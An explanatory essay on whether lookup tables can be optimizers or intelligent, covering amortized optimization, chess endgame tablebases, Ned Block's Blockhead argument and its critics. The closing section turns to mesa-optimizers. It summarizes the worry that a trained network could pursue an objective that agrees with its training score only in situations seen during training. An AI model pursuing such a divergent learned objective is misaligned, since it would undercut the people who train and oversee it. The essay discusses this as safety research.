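# Lookup tables and optimization: can a system that only stores precomputed answers be an optimizer or be intelligent?

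## How a lookup table stores the results of optimization

A lookup table is a program that stores pairs of inputs and outputs. Given an input, it finds the matching entry and returns the stored output. Before electronic calculators, engineers and schoolchildren looked up square roots in printed tables, and computers still use tables where looking up an answer is faster than computing it. If only a finite number of situations can come up in a task, someone could in principle write down a good response to each one in advance, and a machine could then perform the task well just by looking up the responses.

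A machine that only looks up stored answers might play a game without error or hold a sensible conversation, yet it solves no problem when it responds. Whoever or whatever filled in the entries did all the problem-solving earlier. This raises two questions for philosophers of mind and computer scientists: whether the machine is intelligent, and whether it is an optimizer, which loosely means a system that steers toward outcomes that score well by some standard. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other, and whether the machine is conscious is a separate question. These questions also matter in practice because neural networks do much of their work in advance too, during training, and researchers disagree about how far that makes them resemble tables.

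### Functions, programs and policies

A mathematical function specifies only which output goes with each input. A program is a procedure that a machine carries out to get from the input to the output, and many different programs can compute the same function. For example, a lookup table can give square roots to four decimal places by storing them, with one row pairing 2 with 1.4142. Newton's method calculates the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x, say 1.5, and repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x, which gives 1.4167 and then 1.4142. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell the two programs apart, except perhaps by timing them.

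Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same distinction for agents in their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. They define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The agent function is an abstract mapping from every possible history of perceptions to an action, while the agent program is the concrete implementation that runs on a physical machine. The agent function is also commonly called a policy, and different programs can implement the same policy.

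Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step the robot perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible perceptions. Its policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. A table with a row for every possible history of perceptions needs 4 rows for the first step, 16 for the second and 64 for the third, or 84 in total. A program can implement the same policy in three lines that look only at the current perception.

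A table agent's policy is a lookup table keyed on its whole history of observations. Russell and Norvig give a program for such an agent, which adds the latest observation to a stored record, finds that record in the table, and returns the action listed there.

Because the key is the entire history, the table can store more than fixed reflexes. If an agent learns, it may act differently at step 50 because of a mistake it made at step 20. Its action at step 50 still depends only on its history, so a table can store that action. If the agent also randomizes, the table can store the probability of each action. Any policy that runs for a limited number of steps, with a limited number of possible observations at each, has a table version, including the policies of agents that learn, explore or plan.

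Russell and Norvig accept that the table agent behaves correctly, since by definition it implements whatever policy the designer wanted. They informally describe rationality as having every entry in the table filled out correctly. They object to the table on engineering grounds, because the number of rows becomes enormous as histories lengthen, and even when the table would be small, its format doesn't help the designer work out what to write in each row. They hope that AI can do for intelligent behaviour what Newton's method did for square roots, where a five-line program replaced the printed tables. If someone wants the table anyway, some other process has to work out the right entries, and that process is usually optimization.

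### Direct and amortized optimization

To optimize is to find the answer that scores best on some measure. The score usually depends on the circumstances: the best torque for a robot's knee depends on how the robot is standing. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the general problem as

$$y^*(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $y$ is a candidate answer, and $f(y;x)$ measures how bad $y$ is for that case. "Arg min" means the $y$ that makes $f(y;x)$ smallest. For the robot, $x$ would be the angles and speeds of its joints, $y$ the torques to apply, and $f$ some measure of how poorly those torques achieve the goal.

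In direct optimization, a program solves this problem when it receives $x$. It generates candidates and scores them with $f$ until it finds one that is good enough. A chess program that explores possible continuations before each move works this way, and so does a route planner that searches for a path after the driver enters an address.

Amortized optimization moves the work to an earlier time. Instead of solving for one answer, the designer looks for a mapping that turns cases into answers, and judges the mapping by how well it does on average:

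$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f\big(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_\theta$ is the mapping, and $\theta$ is its adjustable settings, such as the weights of a neural network. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over cases, weighted by $p(x)$, the probability of each case. Once the settings are fixed, a new case requires only one pass through the mapping.

"Amortize" is an accounting term for spreading out a cost. Amos traces its use here to variational inference, a branch of statistics in which researchers approximate complicated probability distributions and wanted to avoid running a new optimization for every data point. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) treats several current techniques as forms of amortization, including in-context learning, where a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt.

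The time saved can be very large. Amos compared a trained network with a standard optimizer that worked from scratch on the same 1,024 problems of encoding images of handwritten digits. Their solutions were equally good, but the optimizer took about 8 seconds and the network took 0.4 milliseconds, a speed-up Amos puts at roughly 25,000-fold. In another case, a learned policy chose the torques for a simulated humanoid robot about 1,000 times faster than an optimizer run afresh on each state.

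Amos calls a mapping fully amortized if it never accesses the objective $f$ while producing an answer. The objective shaped the mapping during training, and after that the mapping can run without it. In what Amos calls semi-amortized cases, the system still uses $f$ when producing an answer. For example, a model might start from a learned first guess and then improve it with a few steps that use $f$. Many useful systems are semi-amortized, but a lookup table of answers is fully amortized. The operations researcher Warren Powell, in his guide *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, lists lookup tables, along with neural networks, among the policies that map a situation to a decision without solving an optimization problem.

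### The table as the limiting case

A lookup table is what amortized optimization produces when nobody restricts the mapping. The argument is short. Suppose there are finitely many possible cases, and let $g$ be any assignment of answers to cases whatsoever, with no requirement that it be smooth, simple or learnable. The average cost is a sum with one term per case:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f(g(x); x) = \sum_x p(x)\, f(g(x); x)$$

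Each term involves the answer to a single case. Changing the answer to one case leaves every other term exactly as it was. The one big minimization therefore splits into many small ones:

$$\min_g \sum_x p(x)\, f(g(x); x) = \sum_x p(x)\, \min_{y} f(y; x)$$

The right-hand side is the score of a direct optimizer that solves every case perfectly. The $g$ that achieves this score is a list pairing each case with its best answer, and a program that stores this list and reads from it is a lookup table.

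A real amortized system usually falls short of this score, because one set of weights has to serve all the cases. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) attributes this shortfall, called the amortization gap, to optimizing one shared mapping instead of each example individually. For example, suppose the cases are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the right answers are their squares, and the mapping has to be a straight line. If the three cases are equally likely, the line with the lowest average squared error is $4x - 10/3$, which gives 0.67, 4.67 and 8.67 instead of 1, 4 and 9. Its average squared error is about 0.22, and all of that is the amortization gap, because a table with three rows could store the squares exactly.

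For the input 4, the line gives 12.67, which is wrong (the square is 16) but in the right region. The table gives no answer because it has no row for 4. In the formula, a case that never comes up while the table is being built has probability zero. Its term vanishes from the sum, so every answer to it is equally optimal and the optimization leaves its entry undefined. A programmer can add a default response, but it won't come from the optimization.

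*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive mapping hurts generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training set, and that restricting the mapping guards against this. A lookup table is the most expressive mapping possible, and its perfect score on the cases it covers is no evidence about any other case. One modest advantage of a table is that the lookup itself shows whether a case is missing. A neural network returns an answer, good or bad, for every input. Amos suggests checking the quality of a network's answers where possible and handing the failures to a slower optimizer.

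The derivation also assumes that the best answer depends only on the input, which is not always true. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) derives the exact condition under which an amortized mapping can match separate optimization in variational inference, and finds models for which no mapping can, however expressive it is. In one of its experiments, the best answer for a data point also depended on the previous point. A small network that received both points could match separate optimization, but even a fairly large network that received only the current point could not. Similarly, if a table's key leaves out something that matters, adding more rows with the same kind of key will not help. A table agent reduces this problem by using its entire history as the key, which includes everything the agent has observed. Facts it has never observed can still matter, and then the best a row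 can store is the action that does best on average given that history.

### When building in advance pays

Whether to build a table is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let $B$ be the cost of building it, $s$ the cost of solving one query directly, and $r$ the smaller cost of retrieving one stored answer. Answering $N$ queries costs $Ns$ by direct optimization and $B + Nr$ with the table. The table comes out cheaper when

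$$N > \frac{B}{s - r}$$

that is, when the number of queries exceeds the building cost divided by the saving per query. In Amos's digit example the saving is about 8 seconds per batch. If training the network took ten hours (an invented figure), the network would have paid for itself after 4,500 batches, and Amos notes that training a large model of this kind can involve millions of them. In many other settings the sum goes the other way. Amos warns that learning the amortized model is often more expensive than just solving the original problems.

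Suppose the builder fills in $K$ rows by solving $K$ separate problems from scratch. Then $B$ is at least $Ks$, so by this rule the table saves work only once the queries outnumber the rows, which means the same questions must keep coming back. The builder can avoid this with a method that fills many rows in one pass, so that the work on each row helps with the next.

The rule also gives every second of computing the same weight, but it often matters when the computing happens. A humanoid robot that is about to fall over cannot wait for an optimizer, however little computation the optimizer would use over the robot's lifetime. People build tables and train policies to get answers quickly when they are needed, even though this sometimes takes more computation in total.

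### A five-by-five grid

For example, a walker on a five-by-five grid has to reach a goal in the top right corner in as few steps as possible. The walker starts in some other cell and can step up, down, left or right.

A search program can control the walker. Before each step, it checks the cells next to the walker, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then traces the path back to the walker and returns the first step. From the bottom left corner, the goal is the farthest cell, so the program visits all 25 cells before it returns a move. Often several first steps are equally good, and the program then picks the step to the right.

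The other way is with a table of 24 stored moves, one for every cell except the goal:

```
→  →  →  →  G
→  →  →  →  ↑
→  →  →  →  ↑
→  →  →  →  ↑
→  →  →  →  ↑
```

At each step the table program only reads the arrow for the current cell. A table agent in the strict sense would have one row for every history of cells the walker might have passed through. Here the best move depends only on the walker's current cell, so 24 rows can replace that much longer table.

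The builder can fill in all 24 arrows with a single sweep outward from the goal. The two cells next to the goal get arrows that lead into it, their neighbours get arrows that lead one cell closer, and so on until every cell has one. The sweep visits 25 cells, the same as one search from the far corner. If visiting a cell and looking up an arrow each count as one unit of work, the table saves work once it replaces more than 25/24 such searches, which happens on the walker's second step.

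The two walkers are indistinguishable from outside. Starting in the bottom left corner, both go right four times and up four times. But their programs have little in common. The search program stores the goal's location and compares each cell it visits with that location. The table program stores 24 arrows. Anyone could find the goal by following the arrows, but the program itself never uses the goal's location. Only the sweep used it, before the program ran.

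This table is also very regular. A one-line rule, "go right if you can, otherwise go up", computes the same 24 moves without searching or storing a row for each cell. So a program can be fully amortized without being a table.

### Chess endgame tablebases

Chess endgames are much harder than crossing a five-by-five grid, but people have built enormous tables that play them without error. An endgame tablebase covers every legal position with some small number of pieces on the board, apart from a few exceptions such as positions where castling is still allowed. For each position, it records whether the side to move wins, loses or draws if both players make the best moves, and usually how far off the win is.

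A program builds the table by running the grid sweep on a huge scale, a method the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed in 1965. It starts with every position in which one player is checkmated. It then finds the positions from which the opponent can deliver that mate, then the positions in which every available move allows such a mate, and so on, working back one move at a time. Positions that the sweep never reaches are draws.

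Two rules of chess determine the order in which the tables must be built, as *Op1*, an article from the free online chess site Lichess, explains. A capture turns an eight-piece position into a seven-piece one, so the seven-piece tables must come first. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a different piece, so eight-piece tables with fewer pawns must come before those with more. A correct table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. A builder who assumed that pawns always become queens would need only 8, but would get some positions wrong.

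Bojun Guo finished generating the seven-piece set in August 2018, after five months of running Ronald de Man's software on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads at once. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by the pseudonymous revoof, gives the number of distinct legal positions as 423,836,835,667,331 and the storage as 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position, less than the single bit that is the smallest unit a computer can store separately. The files are this small because they are heavily compressed, which is possible only because the answers are quite regular. In one position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (single moves by one player) before White forces a winning capture.

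The tables have resolved positions that players could not. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had exactly one move that saved the draw, and according to Lichess it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The first program able to resolve the position, FinalGen, appeared in 2012. It uses direct optimization, working through each new position from scratch. The newer table is an example of amortized optimization, because the result for the same position is already stored and only has to be looked up.

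That table belongs to a partial eight-piece set. A complete set would contain about 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> positions, roughly ninety times as many as the seven-piece set, and Lichess does not expect it soon. The partial set is limited to positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's way to promotion, which removes most of the dependencies on other endings. It contains 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but these account for about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. In the formula for amortized optimization, the builders stored answers for positions where $p(x)$ is large.

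A table plays perfectly only by the measure its builder chose. The seven-piece files are built to give the fastest winning capture, pawn move or mate, rather than the fastest checkmate, because chess allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The resulting play can look odd to a human player, as revoof concedes, but it never gives up a win under that rule. A builder who preferred quick mates would have to run the sweep again with a different measure and store a different table.

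These files store results and distances rather than moves. To choose a move, a program lists the legal moves, looks up the position that each would lead to, and picks the best. So the program still compares candidates during play, though it looks only one move ahead. A builder could remove this comparison by storing the chosen move for each position, as in the grid, and the play would be the same. Strong chess engines instead combine the tables with deeper search. Stockfish, one of the best, searches through possible continuations, and when a line of play gets down to seven pieces, it can take the result from the table instead of searching further.

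## Block's argument that a table can answer well without intelligence

A table that could hold a conversation on any subject is a harder case than a chess tablebase. The tablebase answers perfectly, but its lack of intelligence might seem to come from handling only one narrow kind of question. The computer science pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a conversational table could in principle pass a conversational test of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used the idea to argue that a machine could reply sensibly to everything anyone typed to it and still have no intelligence. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead, a name that Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar, in their *Introduction* (2019) to a volume on Block's work, credit to the philosopher Frank Jackson.

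Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than someone else. He defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. This is a structural account of intelligence because it is based on what happens inside the system, whereas a behavioural account is based only on what the system does and would do.

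### Behaviourism in its strongest form

Block wanted to refute the best behavioural account of intelligence, so he spent the first part of his paper improving it. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, each in a separate room, for a fixed time such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. If intelligence simply meant passing the test, a machine that failed because of a blown fuse could not count as intelligent. A behaviourist can avoid this problem by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass, since something can have a disposition and fail to show it on a given day.

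The judge is another weak point, because people can mistake a simple program for an intelligent one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, the program picked out "father" and asked what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd. Block therefore drops the judge and requires only that the replies be "sensible". He doubts that anyone could define "sensible" without assuming what intelligence is, but he grants the behaviourist such a definition for the sake of argument.

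Intelligence is now defined as a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Philosophers had already raised well-known objections to definitions of this kind. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had argued that what a desire makes people do depends on their other mental states. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will not take one if she thinks it is axle grease. Hilary Putnam had imagined people so stoical that they feel pain without being disposed to show it. Paralysed people can also be in pain and do nothing. There are similar cases for intelligence, such as a clever machine that pretends to be stupid because it believes it is better off that way.

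In all these cases the mental state is present and the usual behaviour is missing. They show that the disposition is not necessary for intelligence, but Block noticed that they don't show that it is not sufficient. An actor could fake pain perfectly without feeling any, so a disposition to pain behaviour is not sufficient for pain. It is much harder to see how something with no intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly, since faking it that well seems to take intelligence.

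He then removes the remaining problem by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". A disposition is roughly a set of rules of the form "given input $i$, the system produces output $o$". A capacity adds an internal condition, so its rules have the form "given input $i$ and internal state $s$, the system produces output $o$". The state $s$ might include a person's desire to answer sensibly and working hands, or a machine's intact fuse. A paralysed person and a machine that pretends to be stupid both lack the disposition to reply sensibly, but they have the capacity because they would reply sensibly in the right internal state.

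Block calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli. The system must be able to handle everything the other speaker might have said, as well as what he did say. A strict behaviourist may object that the definition now mentions internal states. Block welcomes the objection because he wants to show that the view fails even with this concession.

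### Two machines that converse by lookup

There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team listing every such string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might imitate a particular person. He suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions. The team records the list on tape.

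The first of his machines searches this tape. Suppose the judge types "Do you like the sea?" The machine finds every string that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, perhaps "Not since the ferry to Norway." If the judge then types "What happened?", the machine finds every string that begins with those three sentences, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence, perhaps "There was a storm, and my sister ate kippers all through it." The reply fits because the team wrote the string as a whole, while the machine only compared letters with letters. If the first random choice had instead produced "I swam every day as a girl", "What happened?" would have led to other strings, with replies such as "I got old."

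In the other version, the team chooses one reply to each remark and arranges the remarks and replies as a tree. "Do you like the sea?" has one reply, and under that reply is a branch for each remark the judge might type next, each with one reply of its own. This tree-searcher is a table agent because the whole conversation so far is the key, and each key has one stored response.

The tree also takes much less storage. If a judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a tree for two turns would hold 1,000 first replies and 1 million second replies. If every remark had ten sensible replies, the string-searcher's tape would need 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 10, or 100 million, strings for the same two turns. Block considers the tree-searcher no more intelligent than the string-searcher.

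Neither machine could answer the judge's questions about this week's news. Block replies that a person can be intelligent without following the news, and that the team could choose to imitate a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

Block also extends the idea from conversation to behaviour in general. Suppose Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that reason. But a picture of ten by ten dots has only $2^{100}$ possible versions, so there are finitely many sequences of pictures in any fixed time. A team could in principle store a response to each sequence, and a robot that looked up those responses could act as sensibly as a Martian.

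### The argument step by step

Block does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the neo-Turing Test conception, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli is intelligent.
2. A string-searcher with a complete tape is logically possible.
3. It would have that capacity.
4. It would not be intelligent.
5. So the neo-Turing Test conception is false.
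6. An intelligent speaker could match the machine in all actual and potential verbal behaviour, and the relevant difference between them would then be how they produce it.
7. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on internal processing.

Step 2 requires very little, because a definition of intelligence has to hold even in imaginary cases. This is Block's main reply to critics who object that the table would be impossibly large. When they object that the machine can pass only tests of limited length, he replies that people have the same limit because they eventually die.

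Block admits that he has not quite established step 6, because a tape full of sensible conversations need not match the conversation of any real person. He thinks this gap is easy to close, because the team could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say to each remark.

The conclusion in step 7 is weaker than it may sound, because psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing but leaves open how many other kinds can produce intelligent behaviour. Block agrees that if humans met Martians who traded with them, wrote for their journals and enjoyed their films, it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent just because their brains worked differently.

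The machine also resolves the earlier puzzle of how something without intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly. The team did all the thinking beforehand, and the machine doesn't need to want to deceive anyone. Block also mentions a person with a photographic memory who recites strings supplied by brilliant philosophers. This example is less convincing because, as he points out, anyone who memorizes strings to seem clever already has some thought and reason.

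### Whose intelligence the replies show

One objection to step 3 is that the machine has no capacity of its own and only passes on that of its programmers. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end, and nobody thinks the radio can converse. Block accepts that both devices are conduits for someone else's intelligence. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear each question before answering it, whereas the programmers never hear the judge's questions, and their influence ended when they finished the tape. In optimization terms, the radio passes each problem to someone who solves it on the spot, while the table already holds the solutions, so the table has a capacity that the radio lacks.

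Block denies that his reasoning would make every machine's intelligence belong to its programmers. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems by general methods, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's even if the parents worked hard to produce it. The string-searcher is different because someone thought of each of its replies in advance, so if it prints a clever pun, the programmers can say which of them came up with it.

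Another critic might object that Block is redefining intelligence by adding a requirement about what goes on inside, when people ordinarily judge it by what someone can do. Block answers with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against the first and the white pieces against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and continues this way to the end. He will either draw both games or win one and lose one. An observer who does not know the method would think him a genius, and would change her mind on learning it. So the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows impressive performances to be misleading, and Block has not had to invent a new one.

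However, the story supports a more modest claim than step 4. Jones is closer to the radio than to the table, because both grandmasters see the position before they choose a move. Block attributes the table's lack of intelligence to the simplicity of its processing, and he says in a note that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. The story might suggest instead that the fault lies in where the table's answers came from, since Jones's moves are misleading because they come from other people.

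### What the machine lacks

Block says that the machine lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and says he wishes he could be more specific. He doesn't think he has to be, because a critic could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

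That is a fair defence of steps 1 to 5, which need only one clear counterexample. It is less helpful for applying psychologism to a new machine, because without an account of richness there is no way to tell whether the machine has enough of it.

Richness might mean avoiding brute force. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested at a conference in 1978 that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of the task multiplies the work. Block replies that this changes the definition in step 1 and gives up the behavioural account, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

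Block also doubts that the condition is enough. He imagines a computer that works out what a particular person would do by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. Other computers might simulate the person's neurons or apply a complete theory of the person's psychology. These machines store no conversations and do a great deal of processing, which need not grow explosively as the conversation continues. Block still thinks they are arguably unintelligent. The particle simulator behaves like someone doing philosophy, but he says it is calculating trajectories. He concedes that he has only sketched the case for this, and his intuition here is much easier to resist than the one about the tape. If he is right, though, richness cannot simply be the amount of processing.

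A recent attempt to put a number on intelligence shows the same difficulty. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure under which a table with $m$ entries of $b$ bits each scores

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 m}{mb}$$

With 1,000 entries of 10 bits each, the score is about 0.001. With a million such entries it falls to about 0.000002, because the storage in the denominator grows a thousandfold while the logarithm in the numerator only doubles. A table large enough for conversation scores close to zero. This matches Block's verdict on the table without relying on intuition. But the score is low because the formula penalizes storage, and a particle simulator could presumably produce the same conversation with far less storage. If Block is right about the simulator, compactness is not what he meant by richness either.

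### If people turned out to work this way

Psychologism has an awkward consequence if human beings turn out to be string-searchers themselves. Block says he is not sure how he would describe that discovery. The word "intelligence" may refer to whatever processing goes on in human heads, in which case the discovery would show that his machine is intelligent after all. He does not think this possibility threatens his view, just as an atheist can admit that if he were God, then God would exist, and still be an atheist.

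In a note, Block leans the other way, arguing that a word like "intelligence" comes with some minimum description that anything it applies to must meet. Tigers, for example, might conceivably turn out to be automata but not ideas. He thinks string-searchers fall below the minimum for intelligence, so on his view the discovery would count against human intelligence rather than in favour of the machine's.

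If the word is tied to human processing, step 4 rests on an empirical claim that people do not work this way. Block finds this claim easy to accept, since it is absurd to suppose that someone long ago recorded the sentences a person would hear and put them, with the replies, in that person's brain. He also says the experimental evidence from psychology points overwhelmingly against this idea. Whether language models work this way is also an empirical question, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) stresses, although Millière and Buckner remark in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment come to life.

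### Does the machine's behaviour give it away?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that it lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and that its processing is irrelevant, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. He explained in an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, that the machine can only reproduce answers it was given in advance, and that it would reply unintelligently if the programmers had given it unintelligent answers. On his account, the judge is fooled only because they do not know this about the machine's abilities.

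Ben-Yami therefore rejects step 6. In his view, the machine and an intelligent speaker do not have the same behavioural capacities, even if their conversations are identical. For example, the machine will print "A kipper is a kind of storm" if someone records it on the tape as a reply, whereas Aunt Bertha will object if someone tells her the same thing.

Block could answer that this compares two different machines. He uses "potential behaviour" to mean what a system would do if its stimuli were different, whereas Ben-Yami keeps the judge's questions the same and changes the tape, which is part of the machine. A surgeon who rearranged Aunt Bertha's brain might make her talk nonsense too, but that would be no reason to call her present conversation unintelligent. To explain why rewriting the tape is more revealing than rearranging the brain, Ben-Yami would probably have to say that Aunt Bertha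 works out her replies while the machine only retrieves them, which is a difference in processing.

Ben-Yami might respond that recording an answer on the tape is more like teaching than surgery. Teaching is a kind of stimulus, so how a system responds to bad teaching is part of its behaviour. But Block describes the team finishing the tape before any conversation starts, and the judge can't add to it by typing. Filling the tape therefore seems more like building the machine than teaching it, so Block's argument seems stronger here.

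However, the position Ben-Yami describes to Marshall is broader than traditional behaviourism. He holds that the criteria for what someone thinks must be publicly observable, but he doesn't limit them to behaviour. Anyone could have watched the programmers fill the tape, so he can count that fact against the machine. But his verdict then depends on how the machine got its answers, not just on its linguistic behaviour.

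### How later thoughts depend on earlier ones

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson accept Block's conclusion in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007) and try to supply the explanation he left out. They imagine a tree that lists every combination of light, pressure and other stimuli that could affect the body of a man called Jones, the movement he would make in response to each, and then every combination that could come next, for 150 years. Jones's Blockhead twin looks like him and has this tree on a chip in its head. The twin would behave exactly as Jones would in every possible situation but, in their view, would have no intelligence.

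They reject the explanation that the twin lacks intelligence because everything it will do is fixed beforehand. If determinism is true, everything people do is also fixed beforehand. If determinism is false because some physical events are random, adding random events to the twin would not make it more rational.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that whether a system is intelligent depends on how its earlier states lead to its later ones. If a brain scientist used a probe to give someone the thought that completes a famous proof, announcing the proof would not show that she was intelligent, because the thought did not develop from her earlier thoughts. They argue that Blockhead is always in this position. In the conversation about the sea, the reply about the storm was on the tape, word for word, before the judge typed anything. The earlier exchange determined only where the machine looked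 next. When the real Aunt Bertha mentions the ferry, her memory of it may lead her to remember the storm and talk about it.

They compare the table to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to another page for the sauce. The duck recipe affects when the cook reads the sauce recipe, but not what the sauce recipe says. Even a sundial built on Monday will work on Tuesday without further effort, because the Monday sundial causes the Tuesday readings, whereas someone who builds a table has to write the Tuesday entries separately.

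This is more informative than "richness", but most computer programs also have fixed instructions, and any machine with a finite memory has finitely many states. Someone could list those states and write down which one follows each of them for every input, and the list would look just like Blockhead's tree. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore have to be talking about the physical mechanism. An adding machine uses its current total to produce the next one, whereas a table of sums already contains the next total, which only has to be looked up. Two machines can differ in this way even if they pass through corresponding states in the same order.

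Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject none of the numbered steps, but they disagree with Block about functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles. Block hoped that his example would help critics of the theory, whereas Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think it refutes only the version that ignores everything between input and output. Their preferred version, common-sense functionalism, already requires beliefs to develop out of earlier beliefs and experiences in the right way, and Blockhead does not meet that requirement.

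Block could include their condition in what he means by richness, but in 1981 he would not have thought it sufficient. His simulators calculate each state from the one before, yet he doubted that they were intelligent. By contrast, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think a functionalist can reasonably attribute a mind to a system in which the people of China control a robot, each doing the job of one neuron by making telephone calls.

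The disagreement about that case later narrowed. According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block's mature view is that a system is intelligent if it has a particular computational property, and that empirical research has to identify the property. By this standard he counts a robot run by the population of China as intelligent, although he has doubted or denied that it would be conscious.

### Accepting that the table is intelligent

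The most direct way to resist the argument is to reject step 4, and some theories of belief seem to support doing so. In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne finds in the work of Dennett and Donald Davidson the idea that our best judgements about what someone believes and desires cannot be wrong. If those judgements rest on behaviour alone, Blockhead has the same beliefs as the person it matches. Pautz and Stoljar take this as a reason to give up such theories. Someone who found the theory more convincing than the intuition could instead accept that Blockhead has beliefs, and it would then be odd to deny that it had any intelligence.

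Block said that his lookup-table machine, Blockhead, has the intelligence of a toaster. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe reply that this is not obvious. Blockhead does process information, though perhaps inefficiently, and they suggest that this, together with its behaviour, might be enough to credit it with some level of intelligence.

Block could ask Oppy and Dowe what the processing contributes, since a pocket calculator and Weizenbaum's psychiatrist also process information. If any processing will do, the case for intelligence rests almost entirely on behaviour, and the original question was whether behaviour is enough. If the processing has to be of a certain kind, Oppy and Dowe have accepted psychologism and disagree with Block only about how demanding the standard should be. The phrase "some level" also moves away from Block's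 question, which was whether the machine has any thought or reason at all.

Still, they are right that Block offers no separate proof of step 4. He describes the machine and expects readers to agree, though he warns in a note that intuitions about strange machines are easy to manipulate. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that the intuition about Blockhead extends what people already think about ordinary cases. For example, someone who can only find square roots by looking them up in a table does not fully understand what a square root is.

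The comparison helps, but people who depend on a table of square roots usually fail when asked to explain what a square root is or to find one that isn't in the table. Blockhead would answer both requests well. The ordinary case therefore supports step 4 only if people withhold credit because of how the person gets the answers, and would still withhold it if the person could answer every question.

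## The view that an optimizer must search while it runs

Block looked inside a machine to decide whether it was intelligent. Some AI safety researchers, for a practical reason, also look inside a system to decide whether it is an optimizer. Training optimizes a neural network's weights so that its outputs score well, and the trained network may itself be an optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call such a network a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and worry that it might pursue an objective that agrees with the training score only in situations that came up during training.

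"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it physically runs, so its input-output behaviour alone is not enough to tell.

### The grid table, clause by clause

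The walker's table of 24 arrows fails every part of this definition.

The search has to be internal. The arrows did come from a kind of search, but a separate program ran it, sweeping outward from the goal, and finished before the table program started.

On this view, an optimizer must have a space of possibilities to search through. In the bottom left corner, the walker could go up or right, and both moves are equally good. The table program reads "right" and never produces "up" as an alternative.

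The system has to pick possibilities that score high, but the table program calculates no scores. Finally, the objective has to be represented inside the system, but the table program doesn't use the goal's location and has no measure of path length.

The search program counts as an optimizer on this view because it checks one cell after another against the stored location of the goal. So only one of the two walkers is an optimizer, although they make identical moves.

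Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer". Their definition also excludes the rule "go right if you can, otherwise go up" and, in their view, image classifiers in general. A neural network can still qualify. They count TreeQN as an optimizer because its designers built a tree search into the network's computation.

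### The bottle cap

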